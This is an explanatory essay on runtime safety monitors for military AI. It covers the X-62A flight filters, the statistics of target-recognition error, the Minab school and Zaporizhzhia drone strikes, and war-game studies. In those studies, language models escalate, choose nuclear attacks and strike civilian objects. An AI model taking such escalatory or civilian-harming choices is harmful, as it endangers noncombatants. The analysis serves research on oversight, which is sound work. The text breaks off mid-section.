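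The plan had three layers of protection. A smallest-change filter would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. If the aircraft still approached the edge of a restricted range of speeds, angles and loads, a separate system would cut off both the network and the filter. A safety pilot on board could also take over at any time. The analysts assumed daylight, good weather, no nearby traffic except a camera aircraft, and a lead pilot who followed a planned manoeuvre. These conditions are sensible for a first test, but almost none of them would hold in combat, and an unmanned wingman would have no safety pilot.

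The real test aircraft is the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Neural networks first flew it in late 2022, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the aircraft's safety system, which was proven in the late 1990s, long before its AI, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are well inside what an F-16 can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called a trip "disconcerting", because at first things still seem to be going wrong. He also said that every AI flight had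 counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16, even though the software was completely unproven.

DARPA reported 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team could keep replacing the network because the safety argument did not depend on it, which is a good demonstration of Simplex's original purpose. But the figures omit the number of safety trips, so they do not show how often a network would have broken a limit if nothing had stopped it. The backup was also a test pilot, which is not an option for a small drone.

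### Guardrails

In September 2024 the X-62A flew with a more advanced filter called Guardrails. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues believe this was the first use of control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Guardrails does not solve the minimisation problem, because the calculations it requires become too slow for a detailed model of an aircraft. Instead, the software repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began its backup manoeuvre now. That manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path is h, and the aircraft receives a mixture of the two sets of commands:

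u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

When h is zero, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. When βh is 3, λ is 0.05 and the pilot hardly notices the filter. The constant β determines how suddenly control passes between the pilot and the backup.

In every test, a human pilot supplied the commands that Guardrails filtered. Singletary and colleagues present the filter as suitable for AI pilots too, and the X-62A can fly under AI control, but none of these flights used a neural network. The pilot often deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test he tried to fly above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then below a floor of 18,700 feet. In another he flew towards a geofence, and after Guardrails turned the aircraft parallel to it, he kept trying to roll back towards it for about 25 seconds.

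The team completed all 14 planned test points in five flights and counted every one as a success. The aircraft stayed inside its altitude limits and geofences. It exceeded the acceleration limit, which was 4 g in the first test, by only fractions of a g. The filter had kept its own commands within the limit, but the real controls' response was more complicated than the modeled one. The model also represents the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind.

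By the arithmetic testers use for trials without failures, 14 successes out of 14 are compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five, even if the tests were independent and typical of later use. The deliberate attempts to break the limits make the result more convincing than that number suggests. A network could still be harder to supervise than a person, because it can change its commands faster than a person can move a stick, and a simplified model predicts rapid changes least accurately.

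### When the sensors are wrong

A filter can only be as accurate as its information about the aircraft. The clearest evidence comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's indoor tests with small drones that imitated spacecraft. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to fly around and inspect a satellite. A smallest-change filter enforced six limits. The collision limit uses the braking formula again. With 5 metres left before contact and a maximum acceleration of 0.078 m/s², the closing speed may be at most 0.88 m/s.

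In one experiment the team replaced the network with a controller built to steer towards a collision. The filter kept the two craft the required 10 metres apart in simulation, but the real drone copying the simulated flight crossed the boundary because the filter didn't have the drone's position. The team then gave the filter the drone's measured position and speed. Small measurement errors again took the craft over the boundary, although the filter held it near 10 metres and prevented a crash. One metre in the simulated orbit was only 1.5 centimetres in the laboratory, so small disturbances to the drone were equivalent to much larger ones in orbit.

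When the team fed the network real measurements, the drone also drifted off its expected path towards the laboratory wall. A second filter, built around the drone's dynamics to protect the equipment, stopped it. Dunlap and colleagues describe the network and filter as robust to disturbances, but this overstates the result because the drone crossed the boundary. They say the filter needs minor improvements before it assures safety in all scenarios, and suggest barrier functions that allow for a known amount of disturbance.

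Such functions work like the 5-metre margin in the braking example and fail if the error exceeds the margin. In war, an enemy may cause the error deliberately, for example by sending false satellite navigation signals, so that a geofence filter keeps the drone inside the wrong area. F3269's input manager is meant to catch inconsistent inputs, but it needs a second source of position data that the enemy has not corrupted.

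### Interventions nobody needed

Every margin that prevents a crash also makes the monitor act when there is no danger. A competent driver might start braking 45 metres from the wall and stop comfortably, but the monitor takes over at 55 metres. If engineers allow for the network accelerating during the delay, the monitor takes over at 62 metres.

Guardrails had this problem with the altitude floor, and began to act while the aircraft was still relatively far above it. When the pilot kept pushing against the floor, the aircraft bobbed gently as control passed back and forth. A steeper change in λ would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control, which the team did not want. In the drone tests, one filter enforced its speed limits so often that the network no longer inspected every point on the satellite.

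A Simplex switch can flip back and forth even more abruptly. Designers usually fix this by making the condition for returning control stricter than the condition for taking it. For instance, the monitor might take over when the vehicle is 55 metres from the wall and return control only when it is 70 metres away.

Needless interventions can be dangerous. A fighter may fly low to stay hidden from enemy radar, and a safety system that pulls it up too early makes it visible. Crews may also turn off a system that interferes too often. A test pilot flew an F-35 low over West Virginia in June 2019 partly to confirm that its version of Auto GCAS gave no false warnings at realistic heights.

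### When two limits conflict

At 50 metres from the wall, the vehicle's filter requires at least 2.5 m/s² of braking. If a truck is following so closely that braking harder than 1 m/s² would cause a rear-end collision, no command satisfies both limits, and the minimisation has no solution.

Engineers can combine several barrier functions into one:

h = −(1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(−κhᵢ)

The result is always slightly below the smallest hᵢ, and gets closer to it as κ grows, so the approximation is conservative. With it, the filter can keep using the fast formula for a single limit, but it does not reconcile contradictory limits. Molnar and colleagues call the general conditions for a valid combination an open problem. Kerianne Hobbs told Castrejon in 2023 that combining several types of safety system was one of the biggest challenges in the field.

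The Guardrails team mostly avoided conflicts between limits by choosing a backup maneuver that satisfied them all. The aircraft can make a level turn within the permitted acceleration, staying between the floor and the ceiling while turning away from the geofence. That works for a few fixed limits over an empty test range, but other aircraft, hills and missiles can each require a different escape.

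When no single backup is enough, someone has to rank the limits in advance. F3269 requires a clear priority order for when monitors disagree, but leaves the order to the designer. For a military drone, the designer might have to decide whether crossing a national border is worse than hitting a friendly aircraft. Control theory offers no way to decide this, and commanders should probably do so before the engineers write the software.

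### When no safe backup exists

A small drone can usually stop and hover, and a ground vehicle can brake, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its backup has to remain safe for as long as the aircraft flies. The level turn in Guardrails also relies on the aircraft starting the right way up, and might not work if it starts upside down near the ground.

F3269 deals with this by restricting the mission. It requires a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe in every condition in which the untrusted controller will operate. If either is missing for a condition, the designers must develop it or prohibit operation under that condition. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it crosses a geofence. Ending the flight this way is acceptable only because the aircraft flies over unpopulated areas. A military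 user may find such a restriction harder to accept, because if the only safe area for a backup landing is behind friendly lines, the rule would ban most of the flights that armies want drones for.

A monitor also protects only against dangers that somebody has turned into limits. In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding more limits to prevent this. Rowanhill and colleagues, who proposed certifying a filter instead of a network under US military airworthiness rules, accept that their argument for the requirement on software hazards covers only the hazards that the filter's limits exclude. For each limit, the applicant would need evidence that the model of the aircraft is good enough, that the delays and likely disturbances are known, and that the filter can satisfy all its limits at once.

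## What can failing safely mean when a system identifies targets?

A flight monitor can keep a drone inside a boundary because instruments measure the drone's position and speed, but no instrument measures whether a vehicle is a legitimate target. If the recogniser labels a tractor as a tank, a similar runtime monitor has nothing to check the label against. Designers have to rely on weaker protections, such as signs that the recogniser's output is uncertain, limits that a commander sets before launch, and people who check the reports.

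### When is holding fire safe?

Levelling off makes an aircraft safer for nearly everyone. Holding fire protects people the weapon might have hit by mistake, but it also leaves a real enemy free to shoot. How much a force loses by holding fire depends largely on how long the target will stay where it is. A gun defending a ship against a missile may have only seconds to fire, and wrongly holding fire could lose the ship. With a tank on a road, there are usually minutes to decide. A building will still be there the next day, so an army can check it again without losing much except surprise.

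Let p be the probability that an object is a real target, B the value of destroying a real target, and H the harm of hitting something else. On average, firing does more good than harm only if pB > (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (H + B)

If the harm of striking a wrong target (H) counts for 99 times the value of striking a correct one (B), the probability that the target is correct (p) must be more than 99 per cent before the system fires. Otherwise the system should abstain, which means refusing to classify the object. This rule requires a reliable estimate of p, which is hard to get, and someone has to choose H and B.

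The law limits that choice. It forbids deliberate attacks on civilians whatever the military benefit, and the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who are unsure whether a school or home is civilian to presume that it is. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023.

If a civilian walks into view after the crew of an aircraft has released a laser-guided bomb, the crew can sometimes steer the bomb into open ground. It still explodes, so this works only if there is empty ground within reach. Fail-safe rules can set exact limits, as they do for an older weapon, the anti-personnel mine. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

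An armed drone whose recogniser is in doubt has several options:

| Response | What the drone does | Communications needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Leaves the object alone and keeps searching | None | A real target escapes, and the drone eventually runs out of power |
| Ask a human | Sends a picture and waits for an answer | A two-way link that can carry pictures | Jamming cuts the link, or the reviewer has too little time |
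| Abort | Breaks off an attack it has begun | None if software decides, a link until impact if a person does | The drone has to go somewhere else with a live warhead |
| Return | Flies back to a set point | None, but it needs reliable navigation | It may lack the range, reveal the launch site or endanger its own side |
| Self-destruct | Explodes or disarms itself | None with a timer, a link if a person gives the order | Fragments hit people below, or the mechanism fails |

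The most attractive way to fail safely is to ask a human, but jamming removes that option first. Both armies in Ukraine jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Developers responded with last-mile autonomy, in which an operator picks the target and software stays locked on to it after the link fails. These drones keep going when they lose the link, whereas the designer of a civilian drone would treat that loss as a reason to stop.

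In tests in September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry required each drone to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. At 25 metres per second, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. The ministry says that a human decides to use the technology, but the human makes that decision before those 20 seconds begin. If a bus then pulls alongside the target and the drone has lost its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack.

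### Most alarms can be false even with a good recogniser

Suppose drones pass over 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are targets. The recogniser reports 95 per cent of the targets (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 95 per cent of the other vehicles (its specificity).

| | Reported as a target | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
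| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16 per cent, are right. By the formula above, firing on every alarm would make sense only if destroying a target were worth more than five times the harm of hitting the wrong vehicle.

For 99 per cent of the alarms to be right at the same sensitivity, the recogniser could raise only about one false alarm among the 9,900 other vehicles. That is a false alarm rate of roughly 1 in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 independent trials without an error to confirm it.

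A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If another sensor with the same accuracy checks all 590 alarms, about 90 true and 25 false alarms remain, so 78 per cent of those remaining are correct. But a good decoy may deceive both sensors, and then the second removes few of the false alarms.

A person can also provide the second look. War on the Rocks (2026) cites reports from Gaza of officers spending 20 seconds on each target an algorithm had identified. At that speed, one reviewer would need over three hours for 590 alarms. Five out of six would be false, and a reviewer prone to automation bias would approve many of those. Witnesses also told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio,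 2026).

Real error rates are hard to find. The Pentagon's main targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to 2024 figures in Air Force Times, it was about 60 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. The software has changed since then, and a single accuracy figure does not show how many of its alarms were false. Makers of drone software tend to advertise hits instead. Hindustan Times reports that the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law claims its module raises hit rates two to five times, but a hit rate does not show how often the drone locked on to the wrong object.

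### Limits on area, time and target type

A commander can make the same recogniser's alarms far more reliable by using it only in areas where targets are common. In a strip of the front where half the vehicles are targets, 95 per cent of its alarms would be right. A geofence can enforce this limit, provided the enemy has not falsified the drone's navigation signals.

Time limits matter because the mix of vehicles changes. A road that carries only army traffic during an evacuation may fill with returning families two days later. A one-hour limit also ensures that the commander's information is little more than an hour old when the weapon strikes.

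Limits on target type work best for objects with no civilian version, such as tanks and air-defence radars, rather than trucks or fuel tanks, which can belong to anyone. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed such limits in 2021, along with limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive already requires geographic limits and a way to terminate an attack. He feared that a rewrite ordered within 90 days would weaken such safeguards.

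None of these limits removes the civilians who live inside the area. The limits also restrict what the weapon can be used for, and an army that wants to search a large region for hidden launchers will object to being confined to a small one.

### Calibrated confidence

A recogniser is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right; for example, about 90 per cent of the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence should be correct. In 2017, Guo and colleagues at Cornell found that modern networks were often badly overconfident. One network's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 16.5 percentage points on average when it sorted small photographs into 100 classes.

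Temperature scaling reduced that gap to about 1.3 points. It divides the network's scores by a constant T before turning them into shares. The drone's scores of 4, 2 and 0 for tank, truck and car originally gave shares of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. With T = 2, the shares become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The top label is still tank, but the system's confidence in it is lower. Engineers choose T using pictures kept out of training.

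The repair works only while conditions stay the same. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested several methods on increasingly distorted pictures and found that calibration got worse for every method. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks held up best. The Air Force recogniser had the same problem on military data, reporting 90 per cent confidence when it was right perhaps a quarter of the time.

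Calibration can fail even if every picture looks familiar. Suppose engineers calibrate the recogniser on a range where half the vehicles are targets, and it reports 95 per cent confidence. Those are odds of 19 to 1. On the road where targets are outnumbered 99 to 1, the correct odds are

19 × (1/99) = 0.19

This is a probability of 16 per cent, as in the table of alarms. Engineers can make this correction easily if they know the share of targets on the road. In a war they usually have to guess that share, which changes from valley to valley.

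### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The combine harvester is not on the drone's list of labels, so temperature scaling cannot help with it. The software needs a separate score for how unfamiliar a picture is. The simplest is the network's confidence in its top label, with low confidence taken as a sign of unfamiliarity. It often works better to compare the network's internal representation of the new picture with those of the training pictures. If even the closest are far away, the software abstains.

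These detectors recognise very unfamiliar objects much more easily than objects that resemble the known classes. A standard test shows the detector one familiar and one unfamiliar picture and counts how often it gives the unfamiliar one the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. OpenOOD, a 2023 comparison on ordinary photographs, found that one of the leading methods was right for about 96 per cent of pairs when the unfamiliar picture was very different from the known classes, such as a close-up of a surface, but for only about 78 per cent when it was similar to them. An enemy's new tank and a school minibus that resembles an army van are both examples of the harder case.

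Abstention also gives the enemy a defence. If a drone ignores vehicles that look unfamiliar, the enemy can protect a truck by painting stripes on it. An army may then lower the drone's confidence threshold so that it attacks striped trucks too, which would also remove some of the protection for brightly painted civilian trucks.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a network's shares into a list of plausible labels, with a guaranteed chance that the correct label is on it. Engineers set aside, say, 999 labelled pictures. They give each picture a score of 1 minus the share the network gave the correct label, so a high score means the network did badly. They sort the scores and take the 950th lowest as the cut-off, q. For a new picture, the software lists every label with a share of at least 1 − q.

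If q is 0.9, the list includes every label with a share of 0.1 or more. The drone's original shares of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 would give the list "tank, truck". Having two labels on the list is a sign of doubt, so the drone could hold fire or ask a person.

The guarantee, for a permitted error rate α (here 0.05), is

P(correct label is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

If the new picture comes from the same source as the 999, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls within the lowest 950 is 95 per cent. This works for any network, though a poor one produces longer lists.

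But the 95 per cent is an average over all pictures. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, the lists could leave out the correct label for every target and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can fix this by setting a separate cut-off for each class. They then need at least 19 pictures of each class for a 95 per cent guarantee and 999 for 99.9 per cent, and they may not have 999 pictures of the enemy's newest vehicle.

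Even separate guarantees for each class don't solve the problem of rare targets. If the list includes the right label 95 per cent of the time for each class, up to 5 per cent of the 9,900 other vehicles may still get a list that names only a target, which again means up to 495 false alarms. A commander wants to know how often a vehicle listed as a tank really is a tank, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

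The guarantee assumes that new pictures resemble the calibration pictures, which is its main weakness in war. If a share d of wartime pictures falls outside the calibration mix, the guarantee drops from 1 − α to 1 − α − d. With d at 20 per cent, a 95 per cent guarantee drops to 75 per cent. There is no guarantee for a vehicle missing from the list of labels.

Statisticians have found partial remedies. Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to reweight the calibration pictures, but engineers must know how much more common each kind of picture is in the new setting. In 2021, Gibbs and Candès proposed adjusting the cut-off after each mistake. That suits weather forecasts, which can be checked the next day, but a drone crew often never finds out what it hit.

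### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Weapons analysts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In March, US officials told reporters that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible.

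As of July, the government had still not directly accepted blame or published its findings (Associated Press, 2026). In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials.

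The casualty figures differ. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead and 95 wounded. Michigan Public (2026) gives at least 165 dead, and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175. Iranian state media report 168 children and 14 teachers, while The Straits Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

There is broad agreement that the targeting data were out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times, a wall had separated the school from the compound since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that American databases still listed the site as military. An analyst had noted changes there in 2019, but in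 a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

The role of AI in the deadly strike on a school in Iran is disputed. War on the Rocks repeats a report that an algorithm identified the target. The New Indian Express finds that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently chose the school. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, who apparently did not compare old and new satellite images. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI was at fault and that officials thought human error was likely.

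Bloomberg's later account, summarised by Zee News, makes these versions easier to reconcile. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at US Central Command expected it to find outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Bloomberg's account and Palantir's reply are both right, people relied on a check that nobody had built, and neither "the AI" nor "human error" alone would explain the failure.

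The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* points to a different failure. It reports that three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did issue alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear from the reports whether this platform was part of Maven.

Better calibration would probably not have saved the school. As far as anyone has reported, the mistake was a wrong entry in a database, and an image recogniser's confidence doesn't measure whether such an entry is still true. A rule about dates would have been more useful and, like a flight monitor, would be small enough to verify. Software could block every target whose identification is older than a set limit until someone checks it against a recent image.

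The safeguard would have to be a block because, if CNN's sources are right, a warning had already failed. A block would have met strong resistance. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and nobody has published how many of those targets relied on old data. But this target was a fixed site, and delaying a strike does the least harm when the target cannot move.

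A person with a little time might also have caught the error, since the school had its own website. Cuts had reduced the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, and no member of those teams reviewed the site before the attack, according to Zee News. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports.

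Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has reportedly found some anomalies. If staff do not know how many errors the function misses, they could come to rely on it in the same way as before.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. According to Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to that petrol station and that its software then chose the exact target, "most likely" propane tanks.

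The deaths are undisputed, and there is good evidence that Russia is experimenting with such drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. New York Times reporters photographed Nvidia minicomputers inside two that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed what they were. The evidence about the drone that killed the three people is weaker. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that this drone's wreckage does not appear in the *Times* article. Ukrainian officials say the drone's computer was unencrypted and that they could read which objects it had been trained to attack, but that account comes from one side in the war.

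A missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering by radio, since a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is stronger evidence, but even if the officials have read it correctly, "fully autonomous" may overstate the case. Hindustan Times writes that operators sent the drone to an area without designating a target, but Kramer describes a particular petrol station. If the operators had chosen the tanks at that station as a group, the weapon might count as semi-autonomous under the American definition. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool" trained to track specific objects.

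According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building on its way to the station, so the recogniser may not have made a mistake. Abstention or a conformal list would have made no difference to that crash. Obstacle avoidance might have prevented it, but the drone would then have flown on towards propane tanks in a city, where an explosion could have killed more people. A fuse that arms only just before the drone reaches its chosen target might have spared the people by the wall, though not anyone at the station.

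Limits on area and target type could have prevented the attack, but only if the people launching the drone had wanted them. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming these drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. Fail-safe design helps users who are trying to avoid killing civilians, but it does very little to stop a user who programs a petrol station as the destination and leaves out the radio link that could call off the attack.

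Kramer also reports the argument that AI weapons have an advantage over artillery shells because they can make a decision before striking, while a shell cannot detect what it will hit. That advantage depends on the weapon being able to call off an attack. The published accounts of the Molniya describe software for finding a target but no software for calling off an attack.

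## How reliable are large language models in military decisions?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The US military used such models to identify and rank targets in the 2026 war against Iran, according to Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026). Nearly all the public evidence on their reliability comes from simulations. In these, models gave different advice when researchers repeated a question, and often marked a school as a military target.

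### What armed forces use them for

The simplest use of large language models is office work. The Pentagon gives its staff a chatbot called GenAI.mil, based on Google's Gemini, for research, formatting documents and analysing images and video (Straight Arrow News, *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal'*). In planning, an officer describes a situation and the model proposes courses of action. The US Army and Marine Corps are among the early users (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024, *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*). Intelligence staff can also have a model summarise reports they have no time to read.

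A language model used in targeting is one part of a larger system. Palantir's Maven software combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications during the Iran war, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The American military had used image recognition in targeting since 2021 and added language models later.

### Why text is harder to test than a label

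A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. It scores every possible continuation, and the softmax formula turns the scores into shares, as in the drone's recogniser. The software then draws one continuation at random according to the shares, adds it to the text and repeats. The temperature, the same divisor that engineers use to calibrate a recogniser, controls how random the draw is. The software almost always takes the top choice at a temperature near zero, but often takes a different one at a temperature of 1. Even if the top choice has a 90 per cent share at every step, the chance of taking it 100 times in a row is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

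A language model's answers to the same question will rarely match word for word, so testers have to decide which differences matter. They can count how often a classifier labels a truck as a tank, but a question such as "how should we respond to this blockade?" has no agreed answer to check against. Comparing the wording doesn't settle the matter, because two good plans may share hardly a sentence, and a single "not" can reverse a plan's meaning. Until testers agree on what counts as a failure, they cannot use the rule that 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

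A reviewer can check each claim in a model's summary against its source, but can find an omission only by reading everything the model read.

### The 2024 escalation experiments

The first researchers to measure these models in war games avoided the problem by offering a fixed menu of actions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight imaginary nations interact for 14 simulated days. In each game, one language model played all eight nations. Each day it could send messages and choose up to three of 27 actions per nation, from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three scenarios, which began with an invasion, a cyber attack or no incident, and ran ten games for each combination of model and scenario.

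They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level x a score of 2ˣ − 4, so de-escalation scores −2 and a nuclear action scores 60. The table shows the games that began without an incident.

| Model | Violent actions, share of all | Nuclear actions, share of all | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
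| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |

Even a share of 0.21 per cent means 1.2 nuclear actions per simulated fortnight. GPT-4-Base was much worse because it lacked the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

The escalation score is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Llama-2-Chat has the lowest score in the table although it used nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored twice as high without using any violence. The score adds up all of a nation's actions, so a model that often threatens and spies can score higher than a less active one that occasionally starts a war.

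Rivera and colleagues found that every model escalated at first and none significantly de-escalated over the two weeks. But the game had no human players for comparison, and some of the nations had conflicting goals from the start. Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept.

### How the models compared with experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between American and Chinese vessels near the Taiwan Strait. The 214 national security experts played in 48 teams. In the first of two moves, each team set rules for using a new AI weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed Chinese sailors, and each team planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, with one model simulating a whole team's discussion.

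GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than a demonstration of agreement, especially with only 48 human teams. The more capable models were less similar to the experts by this measure, so one cannot assume that a model's judgement will become closer to that of experts as it becomes more capable.

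Some of the differences are worrying. Adding three priorities from the president to the briefing, the last of which was to avoid an escalating crisis with China, made GPT-3.5 *more* likely to fire on Chinese vessels. Whether the simulated players were "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to any model. The players were also far too polite in their discussions and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions asked them to. A commander who used such a discussion to test a plan would get agreement instead of criticism.

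The game was designed to have no best move, so the experts' choices can't be treated as the correct answers. After a first move that calmed the situation, 65 per cent of the human teams still acted aggressively in the second. The figure was 73 per cent for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and 86 per cent for GPT-4o.

### Asking the same question twenty times

Shrivastava and colleagues dropped the menu and let five models write their advice freely in a version of the same crisis. They collected 20 answers to an identical question, which makes 190 pairs, and averaged the inconsistency of each pair:

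I = average of [1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ)]

B is a similarity score from another language model, which compares the meanings of words in context. "Consumers prefer imported cars" should therefore count as similar to "people like foreign cars". To calibrate the measure, the team altered ordinary texts. Replacing words with synonyms gave an inconsistency of 0.08, reordering sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning gave 0.37. The team treated an inconsistency of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance.

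All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and the OpenAI models still did so at a temperature of 0.2. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but officers would not all phrase a question the same way, so the team also tested 20 rewordings with the same meaning. The answers varied less than before, but still more than wording alone would explain.

The inconsistency score does not show whether the differences between answers would matter to a president. One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73, among the worst results. Both recommended going to the United Nations and talking to the other side, but one would have withdrawn a damaged destroyer and the other would have spent $200 million on automated defences. Neither plan starts a war. A model that recommended the same disastrous attack every time would have a perfect score of zero. Human advisers also disagree, and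 nobody measured their disagreement on the same scale.

### What newer models do in war games

All the models in these three studies are obsolete. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated Rivera's game with two simple changes to how people use the models and reported much less escalation. It also reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in tests. Together, these results suggest that escalation depends on the model and its instructions. This is encouraging for careful users, though careless use could presumably increase escalation just as easily.

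*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted Rivera's design to measure legal and moral harm instead of escalation. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all chose to strike civilian objects in some of its simulations.

The newest of these studies, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model play opposing leaders in nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of the games, and the other side seldom backed down. Greater capability alone has therefore not stopped models from choosing nuclear weapons. The result doesn't show that models have become more warlike since 2024, because a game about nuclear crises gives far more occasion for nuclear use than one that begins with eight nations at peace.

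### The Vals AI test

A test from November 2026 is closer to targeting. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates models and whose customers include parts of the US government, tested 14 current models, including Chinese ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes three settings.

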